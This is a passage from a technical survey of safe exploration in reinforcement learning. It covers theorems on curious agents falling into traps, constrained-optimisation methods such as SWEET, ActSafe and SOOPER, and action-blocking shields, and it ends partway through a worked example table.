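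Two other agents, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, achieve weak asymptotic optimality. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) adapts Thompson sampling to this setting. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. BayesExp explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of both, along with Inq, in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three kinds of agent explored until they fell into traps.

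The agents' initial beliefs included the risk of traps. They treated each cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Stepping into an unknown cell is therefore a very bad choice for an agent interested only in reward, since it carries a one-in-four chance of entering a trap and receiving −30 at every later step. The grid is much harsher than most real tasks, though, and the approximate agents planned only six steps ahead. The experiment shows that the danger can appear in a short run, but not how often it would appear elsewhere.

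### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that weights all computable environments by their simplicity and picks the policy with the highest expected reward across them. It is the standard model of a Bayes-optimal agent in this field, but it isn't asymptotically optimal. Unlike agents with a novelty bonus, AIXI explores only where it expects exploring to be useful and stops once it is certain enough, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

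Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some step i and 1 from then on, or else 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i, so it assigns probability 1/4 to action 1 giving a reward of 1 from the beginning. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

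Always taking action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries action 1 once at step 0, stays with it if it pays and otherwise goes back to action 0 for good. The value is then

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100. The chance that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103, and even if we assume that a second trial would succeed whenever success is still possible, the value of making one is at most

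1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the 0.5 from never trying again. The agent therefore leaves action 1 alone for the rest of its life. (Step 100 is a generous choice. By the same bound, a failure at step 9 would already be enough.)

If action 1 does begin to pay at step 200, the agent will forever earn half of what it could and never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would find out, because it would keep trying the action from time to time. In this example, the agent gives up only one step's reward per trial. If the action might also be fatal, the agent stays alive by not trying it.

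A Bayes-optimal agent can still be unsafe. Suppose the first trial carried a known chance q of death, with no reward afterwards. The agent would still make the trial if (1 − q) × 0.5875 were more than 0.5, so it would accept nearly a 15 per cent chance of dying at step 0.

When Cohen presented the paper online in *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, the researcher Wei Dai asked why it didn't simply conclude that we should use Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior (the set of probabilities an agent starts with). We therefore can't infer much about how much an agent will explore or learn from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal. Cohen thought that a Bayes-optimal agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nothing ensures the balance is right.

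A poor prior can also make an agent too timid. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some priors prevent AIXI from ever becoming optimal, and that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce the problem. But if the added exploration makes the agent asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that the agent again risks destruction.

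One alternative is an agent that assigns no probability to its world being risky. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests such an agent, which ranks actions by how well they would do in the worse case. In a test where only 1 world in 100 was risky, this agent lost substantially more reward than ordinary Bayesian agents did.

### Infinite time and every computable world

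The theorem puts no time limit on the agent's destruction. If each visit to the ledge had a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, the agent that explores with probability 1/t would face a risk of only about 1 in 47,000 over its first billion steps, which most owners of a robot would accept. This makes the theorem less useful as a forecast, but it makes asymptotic optimality an equally weak guarantee, since an agent could behave absurdly for a billion steps and still satisfy it. For an agent to learn what it needs within a robot's working life, it has to carry out the risky trials within that time too.

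A more serious objection is that the argument requires the agent to do well in too wide a range of environments. In the same online discussion, a commenter pointed out that these include universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas we know that ours won't. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and destroying ourselves.

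A simple case supports this argument. Suppose an agent knows that its world consists of two levers, each with a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward. If it pulls one lever ten times, gets nothing and never tries it again, then in some worlds it has given up the better lever because of bad luck. To identify the better lever with probability 1 in every such world, it has to keep pulling both. If it also doesn't know whether a pull can kill it, it has to keep pulling even in worlds where a pull can be fatal, because any run of pulls it survives is equally consistent with a harmless lever. Fixed laws of nature are therefore not enough to keep the agent alive.

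Knowledge about the danger itself does help. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for a newsletter on AI alignment, agreed with its main point but argued that some exploration can be safe. He often tries foods without knowing whether he will like them, but is quite confident they won't kill him. An agent with a good model of its world could likewise explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that no permanent harm will follow. This limits what the agent can learn, because it can't investigate a question if finding the answer might be fatal.

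The theorem doesn't apply to most practical agents. Occasional random actions don't make an agent optimal in every computable world, because it could miss something that appears only at increasingly rare moments. The robot on the ledge isn't asymptotically optimal either, because it gives up after 79 visits. But it would almost certainly have fallen by then, so an agent the theorem doesn't cover can still be unsafe.

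### Whether a weaker standard escapes

Other researchers have criticised asymptotic optimality as a standard. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), observes that it gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and even requires the agent to explore them all, "because they might contain hidden treasure". *AIXIjs* (2017) concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it a serious weakness that an agent can jump into a trap and still meet the standard.

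A natural remedy is to judge the agent by its regret, the reward it has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. The usual requirement is that regret grow more slowly than time, but no agent can guarantee this in a world with traps. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a trap that pays nothing, and the agent can't tell them apart. Whatever it does, there is at least one arrangement of the doors in which it has no better than an even chance of choosing correctly, and a wrong choice loses it a reward of 1 at every later step. Leike shows in his thesis that the guarantee becomes possible if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, but that assumption rules out traps.

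*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) sets a more lenient standard, requiring only that the gap between V* and V end up no larger than some small ε. The agent designed to meet it takes a random action with a fixed probability at every step, so it never stops exploring. With two actions and a probability of 0.01, the agent performs any given sequence of three actions at least once every 8 million steps on average. If one of those sequences is fatal and remains available, the agent will eventually perform it.

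The lenient standard allows an agent to explore less than this one does. In the proof above, the agent had to keep jumping because each refusal gave up the full difference between its own value and 1. If that difference is at most ε, the standard no longer requires the jump. An agent that is already doing nearly as well as it thinks possible can therefore stop exploring and still meet the standard.

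*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) deliberately creates a similar situation. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. An agent used to ordinary rewards therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from anything unfamiliar, so it does not start exploring on its own. It learns new things by handing control to a mentor, as does Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues built in response to their theorem.

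Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with its best mentor instead of the best possible policy. They prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor shrinks to zero. If L is large enough, the agent will also never be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently short program can recognise, so it avoids any simple catastrophe that every mentor avoids. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not distinguish between good and bad novelty. If a valuable result requires better performance than any mentor can manage, the agent may be unable to reach it for the same reason that it cannot cause a catastrophe.

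## The view that constraints can make curiosity safe at little cost

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent stays safe by leaving the exploring to its mentor. Many reinforcement learning researchers think an agent can do its own exploring if the designer first sets a limit on harm, and that its curiosity needs no other restriction. The most optimistic result in this line of work is a theorem that the limit barely increases the amount of data an agent needs.

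### Separating the task from the harm

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, where the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost within the budget d. A curious agent adds its exploration bonus to the reward and leaves the constraint unchanged, so no bonus can make up for going over budget. In the ledge example, by contrast, each fall took 1 away from the same total that the bonus increased, so a large enough bonus made the falls worthwhile.

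Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to study safe exploration. They prefer constraints to a fixed penalty for two reasons. First, a designer who wants, say, at most one collision per episode can't work out beforehand which penalty will produce that. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't keep the agent within the limit while it is learning. They also expect constraints to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A robot shouldn't hit people whatever it is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help with the next.

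One objection is that constraints only move the problem, because someone still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with reward functions. This reply is weaker for a curious agent, which seeks out situations that nobody has judged yet.

### Putting a price on cost

A common way to train an agent under a constraint is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a price λ on each unit of cost. The agent maximises

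r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ − λ·c

and after each batch of episodes the training program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(C − d))

Here C is the average cost per episode in that batch and α is a step size. The penalty weight rises when C is above the budget and falls when it is below.

Suppose the limit is one fall per episode, the penalty per fall is 2 and the step size is 0.1. If the robot averages three falls per episode, the new penalty is 2 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 2.2. If it doesn't fall in the next batch, the penalty drops to 2.1.

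Nobody has to guess the right penalty, which removes the first of the two problems with fixed penalties. The second remains, because the price can rise only after the agent has gone over budget. As long as the price stays above zero, adding up the updates gives

rise in price = α × (total cost above budget)

where the total counts one average per batch and batches under budget count as negative.

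Now suppose the robot has settled at a penalty of 2 per fall and then discovers a new ledge, where each visit earns a bonus of 0.51 and carries a 10 per cent chance of a fall. Staying in the room earns 0.01, so the ledge is the better choice until the penalty reaches 5. Raising the penalty by 3 takes at least 30 more falls than the robot's budget allows, even if each batch is a single episode. In practice the bonus fades in the meantime, which reduces the number of falls. But the penalty is then too high for the remaining bonus and drops by at most 0.1 per batch, so the robot avoids risks that would now fit its budget. An exploration bonus changes throughout training, and the penalty always lags behind it.

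A larger step size shortens the lag. With α = 1, three falls over budget would be enough, but the penalty weight would also jump after every lucky or unlucky batch. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) describe several variants of the method that try to damp the resulting swings in cost. They also point out that with a budget of zero, the penalty weight can never fall, because measured cost can't be negative. If the weight starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the agent may stay overly cautious permanently.

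The lag follows from the update rule, but there is little direct evidence of how much the lag harms curious agents, because the benchmark studies below train their Lagrangian agents without a novelty bonus. The closest experiment is the spacecraft docking one described earlier, where a bonus for success partly offset the loss of future reward meant to enforce a speed limit.

### Safety Gym and its successor

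Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments, to compare constrained agents. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's reward, whether the final policy keeps to its constraints, and the average cost over all of training, which is the only one that measures safe exploration.

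They were surprised to find that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) did worse than the Lagrangian methods. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so one might expect it to avoid the lag.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the benchmark's successor. Wagner and colleagues used it to compare eleven methods on seven tasks with a cost budget of zero, training each for 20 million steps. They measured the share of episodes without any violation and the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives results for four of the methods on a hard task, Point Goal, and an easier one, Car Circle. SB-TRPO is the method Wagner and colleagues propose, and PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms.

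| Method | Point Goal: safe reward | Point Goal: episodes without violation | Car Circle: safe reward | Car Circle: episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 68% | 7.5 | 99% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 1.3 | 47% | 7.5 | 86% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | 11 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 0.96 | 99% |

On Point Goal, the safest of the eleven methods still broke the constraint in 12 per cent of episodes, and its safe reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues think this is partly because costs are rare and therefore hard to learn from, and they recommend adding separate safeguards when the agent is deployed. When they raised the limit for the other methods to a cost of 15 per episode, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, the methods earned modestly more but were clearly less safe.

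Wagner and colleagues also show with a small example how CPO can stop an agent from learning. The reward lies in a second state, where one action is safe and the other is risky, so the best policy is to go there and take the safe action. An untrained agent sometimes takes the risky one, so going there has a cost. When CPO is over budget, it makes the change that reduces cost the most, which in this example never makes the agent more likely to enter the second state than it was at the start. The agent therefore avoids a place it could have learned to use safely, much as the agents on the invisible path stayed on tiles they already knew. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible reduction in cost, 75 per cent in the experiments, which leaves room to improve the reward as well. For an idealised version with finitely many states, they prove that this leads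 to zero cost and the highest reward that any zero-cost policy can earn.

All these figures describe agents near the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where any damage is contained, and they treat safe exploration as out of scope. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that, on the same benchmark, filtering the agent's actions can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training while matching or beating the performance of constrained methods.

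### SWEET: exploring within the budget

The case for constraints would be stronger if an agent could stay within its budget from the first episode and still learn everything it needs. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) prove a result of this kind in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. Their agent first explores with no external reward. It then receives a reward function, and possibly a new cost function and budget, and has to find a good policy without collecting more data.

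Their method, SWEET, needs a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. The agent runs the baseline policy and records which states follow which actions.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities from these records. For each policy π, it also calculates an error bound U(π), the furthest that any estimate of the policy's expected reward or cost could be from the truth.
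3. It keeps every policy whose estimated cost plus U(π) is within the budget. Until the baseline itself passes a slightly stricter version of this test, the agent keeps only the baseline.
4. Among the policies it has kept, it runs the one with the largest U(π), adds the new data and returns to step 2.
5. It stops exploring once even the largest U(π) among these policies is below a set threshold and the baseline has passed its test.

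When there are finitely many states, the agent calculates U(π) from a novelty bonus proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of times it has tried an action in a state. SWEET is therefore a curious agent, although it has no other reward while it explores. Uncertainty about a policy counts against it in step 3 and in its favor in step 4.

Suppose the budget is 0.10, on a scale where no episode can cost more than 1. Policy A has an estimated cost of 0.03 and an error bound of 0.05, policy B has 0.02 and 0.09, and policy C has 0.07 and 0.02. The agent would learn most from B, but B's estimated cost plus its error bound is 0.11, which is over budget. The totals for A and C are 0.08 and 0.09, so the agent can run either, and it runs A because it would learn more from A than from C. If A passes through some of the same states as B, the new data might reduce B's error bound to 0.07. B's total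 would then be 0.09, and the agent could run it.

Since the budget may change after exploration ends, the agent's model has to be accurate even for policies that are over the present budget. It seems that an agent that never runs such a policy couldn't learn this much about it. The proof gets around this by mixing policies. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 0.06 and some dangerous policy has an expected cost of 0.50. An agent that follows the dangerous policy in a randomly chosen one episode out of 11, and the baseline in the rest, has an expected cost of

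(10/11) × 0.06 + (1/11) × 0.50 = 0.10

Leaving model error aside, this mixture is within the budget. The agent's uncertainty about the mixture is at least one eleventh of its uncertainty about the dangerous policy. So once the agent has little uncertainty about every policy it is allowed to run, it can't have much about the dangerous one.

SWEET can learn so much in large part because its budget limits expected cost. "Zero constraint violation" means the policy's expected cost is within the budget in every episode. A few episodes can still go very badly, which may be acceptable if the harm is a scratched bumper but is much harder to accept if the harm is permanent.

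### How much extra data SWEET needs

To measure how much safety slows learning, Huang and colleagues use the number of exploration episodes sufficient to find a policy within ε of the best. In the table, H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. A low-rank problem may have far too many states to count, but D hidden features determine all the transition probabilities. The entries give only the term that dominates when ε is small, without constants or logarithms.

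| Problem | No constraint | Constraint during exploration | New constraint afterwards as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | HS²A/ε² | HS²A/(Δ²ε²) | HS²A/(Δ²Δ_min²ε²) |
| Low rank | H³D⁴A²/ε² | H³D⁴A²/(κ²Δ²ε²) | H³D⁴A²/(κ²Δ²Δ_min²ε²) |

Δ is the gap between the exploration budget and the cost of the safest possible policy, κ is the margin by which the baseline is known to stay under budget, and Δ_min is the smallest gap allowed for any constraint, including later ones.

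As the problem gets larger or the required accuracy gets stricter, the number of episodes needed grows in the same way with or without a constraint. This is what the paper's title means by "nearly no additional" data. For finitely many states, the bound without a constraint matches the best earlier result. For low-rank problems, it is far better than an earlier bound of H²²D⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰, but that improvement comes from a better algorithm and doesn't show that safety requires no extra data.

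The factors in Δ and κ can be very large. In the example above, the budget is 0.10, so if the safest policy has no cost, Δ is 0.10 and 1/Δ² is 100. The bound for finitely many states is then 100 times larger than without a constraint. The baseline's margin, κ, is 0.04, which makes the bound for low-rank problems 62,500 times larger. These are upper bounds, so an agent might need far fewer episodes in practice. But the theorem supports the claim that constraints add few episodes only when the budget is large and the baseline stays well below it.

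### ActSafe: curiosity first, reward later

SWEET's guarantees cover finite and low-rank problems. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) brings a similar idea to robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Its agent learns a model of how its actions affect the world, along with the model's epistemic uncertainty at each point. For a number of episodes, this uncertainty is its only reward, and then the agent switches to the external reward. In both phases, it may use only policies that would stay within budget even under the worst model its data still allow.

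Curiosity can help keep the agent safe. The agent starts with a few policies it knows to be safe, and the best policy may not be among them. By reducing its uncertainty, the agent can show that more policies are safe and use those too. An agent that only pursues reward has no reason to collect data to show this, so it may never be allowed to use the best policy.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. They also prove that after enough episodes the agent finds a policy close to the best one it can reach by expanding its starting group of policies step by step. The proof does not cover better safe policies that this expansion cannot reach. The number of episodes the theorem requires grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so it is of little use for planning a real experiment.

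In two simulated balancing tasks, where the implementation was close to the theory, the agent explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraint. A version that ignored model uncertainty when checking for safety violated it, as did an existing curious agent with no safety mechanism. Avoiding violations left the safe agent with a lower final reward than either.

In Safety Gym, As and colleagues then gave the agent camera images. A neural network that starts with random weights can't tell which actions are safe, so every agent had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations didn't count. This was less than 5 per cent of all the data collected. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated its constraint much less than the other methods, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward.

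They also tested three navigation tasks with sparse rewards. ActSafe broke its constraint just once and did far better than an agent that pursued only the external reward. In another sparse task, swinging up a pole on a cart, only the two agents with an uncertainty bonus learned anything useful. An agent that explored at random did worse than ActSafe, even though it was free to be unsafe. These results support the view that curiosity and constraints can work together, at least once an agent has enough data to tell roughly where the danger is.

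### SOOPER: a safe policy to fall back on

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticise ActSafe for spending its first stage on exploration unrelated to its task. ActSafe's guarantee of good performance applies only to the final policy, so it may perform arbitrarily badly until then. Their own method, SOOPER, explores and pursues its task at the same time. It starts with a cautious, usually mediocre prior policy that comes from a simulator or previously collected data.

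On the real system, the agent checks every action before taking it. It adds the cost so far in the episode to a worst-case estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy for that step.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 2. A shortcut with a worst-case future cost of 2.5 would bring the total to 4.5, so the agent may take it. Later, its cost so far is 3 and the next shortcut has a worst-case future cost of 2.2. The total would be 5.2, which is over the budget, so the prior policy chooses the action. (The actual calculation also gives later costs less weight.) To estimate the worst case without searching every possible model, the agent uses its best model and adds an extra cost wherever that model is uncertain.

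The agent explores out of curiosity mainly in the learned model, where accidents do no harm. It trains there on simulated episodes, receiving both the task's reward and a bonus for epistemic uncertainty. A simulated episode ends whenever the safety check would have called in the prior policy, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the check when it can do better by itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings in two tasks, the agent's safety costs remained high, because its training no longer accounted for the prior policy stepping in.

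They prove that the agent stays within budget in every episode with high probability. They also bound its regret, which here is the total reward it loses over N episodes compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint:

R(N) ≤ O(Γ^(7/2)·√N)

Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment, and it grows with the number of episodes, N. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, which happens only if the environment is fairly smooth.

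### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking, navigation and driving. They trained the prior policy with slightly wrong physics, then let the agent continue learning with the correct physics. In the driving task, the prior policy came from a simulator that ignored how the tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning in all five tasks and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within budget. The comparison included a Lagrangian-type method and SAILR, which also has a backup policy. The budget results are averages over 128 runs, so single runs may have exceeded the budget.

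They then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, the agent ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as its prior policy and satisfied the constraint throughout. How much hitting a tyre counted towards the constraint depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump added little. This is still better evidence than most simulated results, because the car had delays and random disturbances that a simulator can easily leave out.

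The prior policy helps with exploration as well as safety. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal the agent had to find. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, including one that used the prior policy only as a safety backup. An agent that started from the prior policy but braked whenever it was in danger stayed safe and learned the task, though more slowly than SOOPER.

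In the cart-and-pole task, with a small exploration bonus the agent explored too little to expand what it could safely do, while with a large one it sacrificed reward to explore. The difference shrank as training went on. Increasing the extra penalty for uncertainty kept the agent within its safety limit more reliably with no significant loss of performance, though lower settings scored higher. These results fit the view that safety can require little loss of performance, but they come from one task, and the agent already had a policy that could do it.

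### What the guarantees require

Each guarantee depends on something the agent knows before it starts and on a simple enough environment.

| | SWEET | ActSafe | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy at the start | One, with a known margin below the budget | At least one | One that is safe under every model considered plausible at the start |
| Environment | Finitely many states, or low rank with the true model on a list of candidates | Smooth, with Gaussian noise | Smooth to a known degree, with Gaussian noise |
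| Cost function | Known | Known | Known, or learned if it is smooth too |
| What the agent achieves | Near-best policy for any later reward and feasible budget | Near-best policy among those it can reach from its starting group | Average loss that shrinks towards zero |

SOOPER also assumes that the prior policy's expected cost is limited from every state, not just from the usual starting points. This matters because the agent may switch to the prior policy in a state that the policy would never have reached by itself, and a policy that is safe from the usual starting points might not be safe from there.

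ActSafe and SOOPER also need a model that estimates its own uncertainty. In the proofs, the true environment stays within the model's error bars with high probability. The larger experiments instead estimate uncertainty from how much a group of neural networks disagree. If all the networks make the same mistake about something unfamiliar, their disagreement is low, so the agent gets neither a bonus for investigating it nor a warning to stay away.

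Huang and colleagues say that an agent that starts with no information about its environment can't be confident of avoiding violations, and As and colleagues also call safety without prior knowledge unrealistic. The results for SWEET, ActSafe and SOOPER therefore don't contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem about agents that have to do well in every computable world. These methods avoid its conclusion because they start with a safe policy in a restricted kind of world and learn over many episodes, each beginning with a reset. The agent in the theorem has to learn from a single run without resets, which Wendl and colleagues list as an open problem.

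## The view that unproven actions must be blocked

SWEET's guarantee limits only expected cost. If a cost of 1 means the machine is destroyed, a budget of 0.10 allows a 10 per cent chance of destruction in every episode, and once the machine is destroyed, no later episodes can bring the average down.

Some researchers therefore want to forbid an action until it is proven safe. This is a strict form of pessimism, which means judging an uncertain action by the worst outcome the data still allow. ActSafe and SOOPER are also pessimistic, but about the expected cost of a whole policy, so they can allow a risky step if the other steps are safe enough. The stricter view requires each state or action to be proven safe on its own. The agent can still use any exploration bonus, but only to rank the actions that remain. The proof can come from a model the designer writes beforehand or from measurements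 the agent makes as it explores.

### Shielding

A shield is a component outside the learner that replaces or forbids actions it cannot show to be safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compare it to a human teacher who steps in only when necessary. They build it from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment, or for some time after an event. It might require that a tank never runs dry, or that a valve stays open for at least three seconds after opening. The model, which they call an abstraction, must include everything relevant to the rule that the environment could do in response to each action. It doesn't need probabilities and can omit details that don't affect the rule.

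A program then treats the rule and the model as a game between two players. The environment chooses what happens next, from whatever the model allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program finds every position from which the agent can avoid losing no matter what the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such position. The shield therefore has to act early. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield must keep it out of every state where braking would come too late.

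Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent doesn't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, and has to learn to run the tank using little energy. In the model, a level above 99 litres or below 1 litre is too close to the limit. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres might flow in over the next three seconds while none flowed out, bringing the level to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because if the valve closed any earlier, 3 litres might drain out before it could reopen, leaving less than 1. Otherwise the agent is free to experiment.

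The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions at each step, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice only when it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from an action it proposed but never carried out. The designer can punish the agent for the proposal, so that it learns to avoid the action without trying it, or credit the proposal with the reward the replacement earned, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing it. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still include unsafe actions. A curious agent probably needs the shield even more. Its visit count for a forbidden place stays at zero, so the novelty bonus there never shrinks, and the agent might well go there first if the shield failed.

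Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. For every blocked action, there is a possible environment, consistent with the model and with everything that has happened, where the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Cohen and colleagues argued from an imagined environment too, but theirs forced the agent to keep jumping off the ledge. A shielded agent must never jump, because it can't rule out that the jump is fatal, so it gives up any guarantee of eventually acting optimally in every computable world.

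The designer doesn't need to know the reward, the exact probabilities or most of the environment's details. But the rule and the model have to be right before learning starts. If a burst pipe fills the tank faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. In the game, an observation that contradicts the model is a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action from then on. A cautious designer would add a separate emergency procedure for this case.

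### Guardian

A recent version of the idea is aimed at agents that learn partly from recorded data and partly from their own experience. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, argue that earlier methods for such agents kept learning stable by holding the agent close to the recorded data, which suppressed exploration. They let the learner propose any action a, and a separate Guardian carries out the permitted action nearest to it:

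a_exec = the permitted a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖²

For example, if the learner selects a 30-degree left turn and the rule permits only 20, the Guardian steers 20. The learner stores only the action the Guardian took, and counts only permitted actions when it estimates future reward. Cai and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the best value achievable with permitted actions, provided every state has at least one.

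The Guardian relies on an external rule that permits or forbids each action in each state, so the rule must already account for any cliffs ahead. The shield for the water tank instead derives its list of permitted actions from the model.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score was 3.02, compared with 2.69 for the best of the other methods. The medians were almost equal, at 1.25 and 1.23. Removing the Guardian lowered the score in all six games where they tried it. In *Amidar*, the score fell from 286 to 172. The agent also visited a wider range of states than agents under three other safety methods, and almost as wide a range as an agent with no guard. This suggests that blocking individual actions needn't confine an agent to a small part of its world.

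However, Atari games make this result more likely. An agent that avoids losing lives can play for longer, so blocking dangerous actions tends to help both its score and its exploration. In other tasks, the agent may learn the most from the forbidden actions.

The Guardian also didn't eliminate violations. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, against 4,156 for the next best method. A Guardian that was always on and had a complete rule would have prevented violations entirely. If a violation destroyed the machine, this one would only delay the loss. The preprint is also unfinished, with placeholder captions on two appendix figures, so its results need independent confirmation.

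### Keeping a way back

Checking each action separately can miss the danger of a whole plan, so Moldovan and Abbeel's method blocks policies instead. The agent may follow a policy only if its estimated chance of returning to where it started, after the correction for unfamiliar states, is at least δ.

Suppose δ is 0.90 and each of two routes has an estimated 0.98 chance of return. The first route crosses ground that the agent knows well, so its correction is only −0.03, which leaves 0.95, and the agent may take it. The second has a correction of −0.12, which leaves 0.86, so the agent may not take it, however large the exploration bonus. But if the two routes share some ground, trips along the first may reduce the second's correction to −0.06, which would leave 0.92 and allow the agent to take it.

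The algorithm picks a policy with a high exploration bonus from those that pass. Moldovan and Abbeel call the result "guaranteed safe, but potentially suboptimal", because the algorithm searches only some of the policies that are guaranteed to be safe. Even so, it explored better than standard methods in their experiments, which included a simulated Martian landscape. One likely reason is that an agent that gets stuck can't explore any further.

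A threshold below 1 brings back part of the problem with averages, because small risks add up over many trips, as they did for the delivery robot.

### Certifying one neighbour at a time

An agent can also gather its own proof that states are safe. In SafeMDP, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, the agent starts with a few states it knows to be safe, which form its safe set. It measures how safe each one is and uses the measurements to certify nearby states, which it adds to the set and can then visit and measure.

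This works only if safety changes gradually from place to place. Let q(x) be the safety of state x, d(x, z) the distance between two states and L the most that safety can change per unit of distance. A measurement at z then guarantees that

q(x) ≥ q(z) − L·d(x, z)

and the agent may enter x only if the right-hand side is at least the safety threshold. Real measurements are noisy, so SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point. It builds on methods for tuning a system by trying different settings, where one can move from any setting to any other. A rover has to travel between its measurements, so SafeMDP also checks that it can reach the new state and get back. The guarantee of return is similar to Moldovan and Abbeel's and takes less computation, but it assumes that every action always has the same result.

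A row of nine cells shows how the safe set grows and where it stops. A cell is safe if its value is 0 or more, and the first cell is known to be safe. The values of neighbouring cells differ by at most 1. The agent moves one cell at a time and can measure a cell's value exactly, but only by standing in it.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
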